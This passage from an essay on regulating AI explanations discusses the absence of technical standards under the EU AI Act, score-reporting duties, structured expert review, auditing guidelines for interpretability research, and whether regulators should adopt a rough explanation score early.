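With Sengupta, they also argue that private companies could enforce such standards. An insurer could examine a model's safety-critical circuits before setting a premium, and a bank could require circuit-level evidence in its contract with a software supplier. One advantage over a legal threshold is that an insurer that relies on a bad score loses its own money and can drop the score at the next renewal. But the evidence would have to be reproducible, and analysts who examine the same network can identify very different circuits. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that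 the field lacks standardised benchmarks and warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story fails under scrutiny.

### What the technical standards contain

Official standards could settle many of these choices but have not yet done so. In March 2026, Hummel and colleagues described the harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act as still to come. A European explanation score would most naturally depend on the standards for Article 13. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations responsible, have more time now that the EU has postponed the duties.

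International bodies have described the problem without setting a pass mark. A 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, stressed the importance of measuring explanation quality, including continuity, consistency and selectivity. The more detailed ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, covers approaches to making AI systems explainable to different groups of people. It is a technical specification, which the International Organization for Standardization uses when a subject is still developing or lacks the agreement needed for a full standard. It could help a company plan its explanations, but it gives inspectors no basis for failing them.

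The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach. Two of its 2021 principles for explainable AI are that an explanation should be meaningful to its audience and correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The first corresponds closely to intelligibility, which is related to plausibility but more useful, and the second to faithfulness. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST asks organisations to explain, validate and document their models, but the framework is voluntary and organisations choose the measures.

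### Duties without a pass mark

A duty to publish scores would require less agreement. The bank would report its result under every setting listed on an official form, instead of choosing one. If an attribution's score depended heavily on the replacement pixels, the company would have to publish the whole range. A court could punish false or missing figures without deciding which setting was right. *Position* (2026) proposes similar reporting for bias, energy use and the origin of data. It calls for common reporting formats across countries but doesn't try to harmonise legal thresholds.

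Publishing a range of deletion scores would mainly help regulators and researchers learn how much the scores vary on real systems, which they need to know before they set any threshold. It wouldn't by itself protect a refused applicant, who is unlikely to know what to do with the scores.

A duty to show that a claim still holds under other analysis settings is more useful for an individual decision. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that missed payments counted against her most. It would have to repeat the analysis with each baseline value and reference group on an agreed list. If missed payments ranked first under 12 of 20 settings and second under the other 8, the bank could say only that they were one of the two main reasons. Mahale's filability rule applies this idea to circuits.

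As with bioequivalence, the company would bear the burden of proof. In court, an applicant's expert could argue that the list left out a reasonable setting and show that the claim fails under it. Judges are used to such disputes, and the argument would be about that particular claim rather than the best general measure of faithfulness. As with Mahale's rule, the regulator would still have to guard against vague claims and flaws that every setting shares.

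Expert review is closest to what courts already do. The Vienna court in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case appointed an expert without needing a score. Review can also be adapted to different legal duties. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, argue that narrow metrics such as fidelity miss the wider context. In their framework, a person affected by a decision most needs an explanation that is easy to understand and suggests what she could change, while an auditor needs one that an expert can verify.

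Reviewers can disagree too, so a regulator should ask them to follow a structured process. For example, in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts read excerpts of technical documentation, rate each excerpt's compliance with an article of the AI Act from 1 to 5, and briefly explain why the rating is neither higher nor lower. A court or a second reviewer can then examine their reasons, which they couldn't do with a number alone.

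*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and publishing assessments of their quality. It points to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, as a model for setting standards. Such a body could give several reviewers one bank's file each year and withdraw accreditation from those whose judgements consistently differed from the others' without good reason. This would cost far more than running a deletion test, so regulators would probably have to limit full reviews to a sample of systems.

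### Guidelines for auditing circuits

Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call on researchers who study the internal workings of networks to develop shared auditing guidelines. Their initial examples are basic checks of whether the researchers tried the method on a random network, tested the explanation on new data, reported negative results and confirmed causal claims by intervening in the model.

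One proposal is an online platform where people can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that would not make a full paper. Researchers would debate draft guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulated, and professional auditors could consult the arguments. The platform has no users yet, and its success depends on researchers doing checks that currently bring them little credit.

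The precedents Lan and colleagues cite concern reporting and judgement more than pass marks. In biology, the MIAME standard lists the minimum information researchers must report about certain genetic experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. In medicine, the GRADE framework helps experts rate how certain the evidence is. An Annex IV file could follow both examples by including a required list of settings and a reviewer's rating of how well the evidence supports the provider's description.

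Some researchers object that standards would restrict a young field, or that a method only needs to work in practice. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should cover only the minimum and remain open to revision, and that people still need a definition of "working". They also warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist, or relying on an auditing system before testing and refining it.

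### Setting a rough number early

Lawmakers could reasonably adopt a score before researchers agree on one. Seth and Sankarapu complain that any explanation is currently acceptable because auditors have no metrics to judge it by. Even a rough score would give companies a target and produce data about real systems. The four-fifths rule was crude from the start, yet agencies and employers used it for almost half a century. A regulator that keeps the power to replace the measure could correct an early mistake.

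The case for waiting is that a bad score can do more harm than having no score. A bank that passed an official test would have a strong defence against an applicant who received a false explanation. Companies would also design their systems around the test, then resist changes that made their investment worthless. But until there is a test, applicants will keep receiving explanations that nobody has checked.

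How the law uses a score matters more than when the score arrives. If a low score brings a fine, the regulator has to be confident in both the measure and the cut-off. If it leads only to an inspection, as a low hiring ratio traditionally led to further enquiry, a mistake does much less harm. In the earlier example, a lawful system with a true score of 82 had a 34% chance of failing a limit of 80. With inspection as the only consequence, failing would mean having to show an inspector the model.

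Even a score used only to trigger inspections has to find false filings more often than choosing banks at random would. A regulator could test this by inspecting a random sample of filings as well as those with low scores, without telling the inspectors which were which. Suppose 30% of the low-scoring filings contained false statements, compared with 10% of the random sample. About 60 filings in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. If the two rates were about the same, the regulator could drop the score before any company had paid a fine because of it.
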